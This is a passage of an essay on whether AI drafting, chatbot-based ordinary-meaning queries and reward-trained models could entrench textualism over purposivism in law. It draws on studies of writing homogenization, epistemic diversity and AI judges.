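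AI drafting is a more likely route to entrenchment. Lawfare reports that two federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft orders containing invented material. By December 2026, the law professor Lawrence Lessig had written about the rise of AI-written judicial opinions in *Against AI-Shaming v2*. A judge who edits a draft will often keep its structure, including which arguments come first and which are left out.

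The most discussed example directly involves a method of legal interpretation. In 2024 Judge Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of the word. Their answers did not decide the case, but he published an opinion suggesting that other judges who care about ordinary meaning might also consult them.

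*Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) explains why the idea appeals to textualists in particular. Textualists present ordinary meaning as a fact about how people use language, and a language model has learned from an enormous amount of ordinary language. A judge can ask a model what percentage of the public would call an ambulance a vehicle. Models' answers to such questions correlate with those of 2,800 survey respondents.

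AI could therefore strengthen textualism even if no rubric favours it, because the textualist's question takes seconds to type and the answer looks like evidence. But AI also makes purposivism easier, since a model can summarize thousands of pages of congressional records that few judges would have time to read. We don't know which effect is larger. To find out, someone would have to count the arguments from text and from purpose in judges' opinions before and after they began using AI.

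Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that a tool's design affects how uncritically judges rely on it. That seems right, since Newsom would have had more reason for doubt if the screen had shown him the answers to nine versions of the question instead of one confident paragraph.

### When the model's text comes back as data

Outside law, there is reasonable evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with a version tuned on human feedback. Only the essays written with the tuned model were more alike than those written alone. This is one of the few results that point to feedback training as the cause.

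The same experiment also gives a reason to worry less, because most of the similarity came from the text the tuned model contributed. The words that people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before.

Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha found a stronger influence in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025). They asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about topics such as food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing toward American styles. This resembles entrenchment more closely, because one group's habits gave way to another's.

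In research, AI may narrow the choice of topics. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million natural science papers in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI-assisted research covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics. The researchers think AI draws scientists toward questions with plenty of data. A small school produces little data, so AI could draw scientists away from it too. But the study compared scientists who had chosen to use AI with those who had not, and much of the AI they used was older than chatbots.

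Expert labels could also pass a model's habits to its successors. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a study in which 16 law professors wrote answers to 40 questions about contract law and then compared answers without knowing who had written them. The professors preferred the AI answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons with a professor's answer. They also flagged AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often than professors' answers, according to Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat*.

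If a developer used those comparisons as labels, the next model would learn to write more like the current ones. That may be an improvement, since the AI answers may have been better. The risk is that an expert who prefers AI answers has good reason to use AI when asked to write a reference answer or a rubric, in which case the developer would get an earlier model's judgment instead of the school's judgment it paid for.

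A simple calculation shows when this feedback would become serious. Suppose half of all lawyers are textualists, and a model that always reasons like a textualist writes 30% of new legal text. Textualist reasoning then makes up 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% of the new text. If lawyers keep their own views, the figure stays at 65%. It rises only if new lawyers learn their method from what they read. Let $h_n$ be the share of textualists in generation $n$, $a$ the share of text that the model writes, and $c$ how closely new lawyers follow what they read, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Then

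$$h_{n+1} = h_n + c\,a\,(1 - h_n)$$

| How closely new lawyers follow what they read ($c$) | Textualists after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 57% | 63% |
| 1 | 65% | 92% | 99% |

The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out resistance, such as purposivists training their own model. But it shows how much depends on $c$, which nobody has measured for a professional method. The essay experiment suggests that $c$ is low over a single afternoon, but it might be higher for a student who learns law from a chatbot for three years.

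### What a losing school loses

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economist Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues studied how dominance affects a field by looking at 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After such a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while other researchers published about 8% more. Many of them came from outside the field, drew on different earlier work, and wrote papers that were unusually likely to be highly cited.

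So a leading figure can keep good ideas out of a field for years. Few of the scientists directly controlled journals or funding, and outsiders seem mostly to have stayed away by choice. A rubric could have a similar effect if young purposivists decided that work every legal model marks down had no future.

But the comparison is also somewhat reassuring, because the fields recovered once the star was gone and an increase of 8% is modest. It is unclear whether a standard built into AI systems would ever end in a similar way. Developers replace models every few months, but they could easily carry the same rubric from one model to the next.

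The philosopher Kevin Zollman has given the best-known argument for keeping a rival approach alive. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) models scientists who choose between two methods without knowing which works better. Each scientist uses the method that looks better so far, sees how often it succeeds, shares the result with some of the others, and updates their beliefs. If early results make the better method look worse, everyone may abandon it, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

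Bad luck of this kind is common in small samples. Suppose the old method succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 55%. The chance that the new method succeeds in fewer than half of its trials is about 26% with ten trials, about 13% with 100, and less than 0.1% with 1,000.

Zollman's example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and were right. In Zollman's model, a group does better if its members don't all hear about a result like the 1954 one at once, or if some are stubborn enough to keep pursuing the idea anyway. But this diversity helps only if it eventually ends. Limited communication slows agreement even on its own, and a group that also has stubborn members can stay divided for too long.

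Training by reward can closely reproduce the problem. A model rewarded more for textualist traces than for purposivist ones soon stops writing the purposivist ones, so graders no longer see any and can't discover that some were better.

Later work has narrowed the argument. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that the group is small, each scientist collects little data, and the two methods are nearly equally good. As the arithmetic above shows, chance is very unlikely to produce misleading results with 1,000 trials, so limiting communication has little left to prevent.

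Another assumption of the model is that everyone can recognize a success, as the breast surgeons could. In a dispute like theirs, a developer has a strong reason to protect a minority school until the trial results are in. Textualists and purposivists have no shared measure of success, so protecting a minority school of law needs a different justification, such as fairness to the people who hold its views or the value of having someone to argue against.

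### Why one method might be better

A developer could accept that AI will strengthen one school and still think this is good, because variation between judges is unjust to the people who appear before them. If the outcome of a car-accident case depends on which judge hears it, one of two litigants with identical cases loses for no good reason. In the experiments by Katz and Zamir, models varied far less than people. A shared method would reduce this arbitrariness even if it were not the best method available.

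Rewarding one school can also help it displace a worse one that is already entrenched. Radical mastectomy stayed dominant for decades because surgeons taught it to their students. A medical model can learn the results of a new trial much faster than a profession can. If surgeons in 1985 had used such a model, with a rubric updated after the trials, it would have helped the better school win, and many women might have avoided the larger operation.

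It's less clear that the same is true of judges. According to a Washington Post column excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the gap between judges and AI shows either the judges' fallibility or their wisdom. Posner leans toward wisdom. Like the AI, law students apply the rules rigidly, and Posner asks whether anyone would want them as judges.

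In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber takes the opposite view to its extreme and imagines a new country in 2030 whose elected legislature writes the laws and whose only judge is a language model called Judge.AI. Before acting, any citizen can ask whether the act would be legal. The answer binds the court, so nobody has to guess. The country has no case law or lawyers.

Kieffaber argues that textualists must welcome this. They defend their method by appealing to values such as democracy and legitimacy, but Kieffaber thinks these defenses all come down to predictability. People can read a law before they act, but they can't know what the legislators who passed it were thinking. Judge.AI would be perfectly predictable, so a textualist who dislikes it must have some moral objection unrelated to textualism.

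The point about fair notice is strong. Someone driving an ambulance up to the park gate would benefit from a binding answer within seconds, whatever the answer was. But that benefit doesn't depend on textualism, which is a problem for Kieffaber. A purposivist Judge.AI that always gave the same answer to the same question would be just as predictable. Once citizens can ask in advance, they no longer need to work out the answer from the words, and predictability stops being a reason to prefer the textualist machine.

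Kieffaber also asks readers to assume that Judge.AI works. It would have to give the same answer however a citizen phrased the question, and GPT-4 did so in only 5 of the 138 insurance disputes. Later models are much more capable, so this obstacle may be temporary.

Coan and Surden's deeper objection is a proposed "law of conservation of judgment", according to which AI can move value judgments from one person or stage to another but can't remove them. A confident, well-organized answer about abortion conceals choices that someone made in framing the question or training the model. *AI and The Ordinance of Reason*, in The New Digest, gives an example from an AI that models the Supreme Court. Its makers chose the model's size partly by analogy with the trade-off between rigid rules and flexible standards, looking for a middle ground that formalists and purposivists could both accept. The number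 of parameters probably has little to do with legal theory, but a litigant would never know that anyone had made such a choice.

Pruss and Allen also reject the claim that AI makes interpretation objective. To show how much discretion remains in finding an ordinary meaning, they describe a Florida judge who struck down a federal mask requirement on public transport in 2022. The judge had to decide whether "sanitation" in a statute meant cleaning something or keeping it clean, and only the second meaning would cover masks. The judge looked at a large collection of texts and decided that the first was more common. Two other analyses, also based on ordinary meaning, reached the opposite conclusion. A judge who asks a chatbot faces similar choices about which model to use and how to word the question.

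Pruss and Allen also argue that accuracy wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a model could predict perfectly what most people think "vehicle" means. Those people never voted on whether ambulances should enter the park, and nobody elected them to decide it. They conclude that the public's answers have no democratic authority over the driver at the gate. A textualist can reply that the legislature had that authority and chose words that the public would understand in a certain way. A more accurate model would not settle this old disagreement about the proper role of courts.
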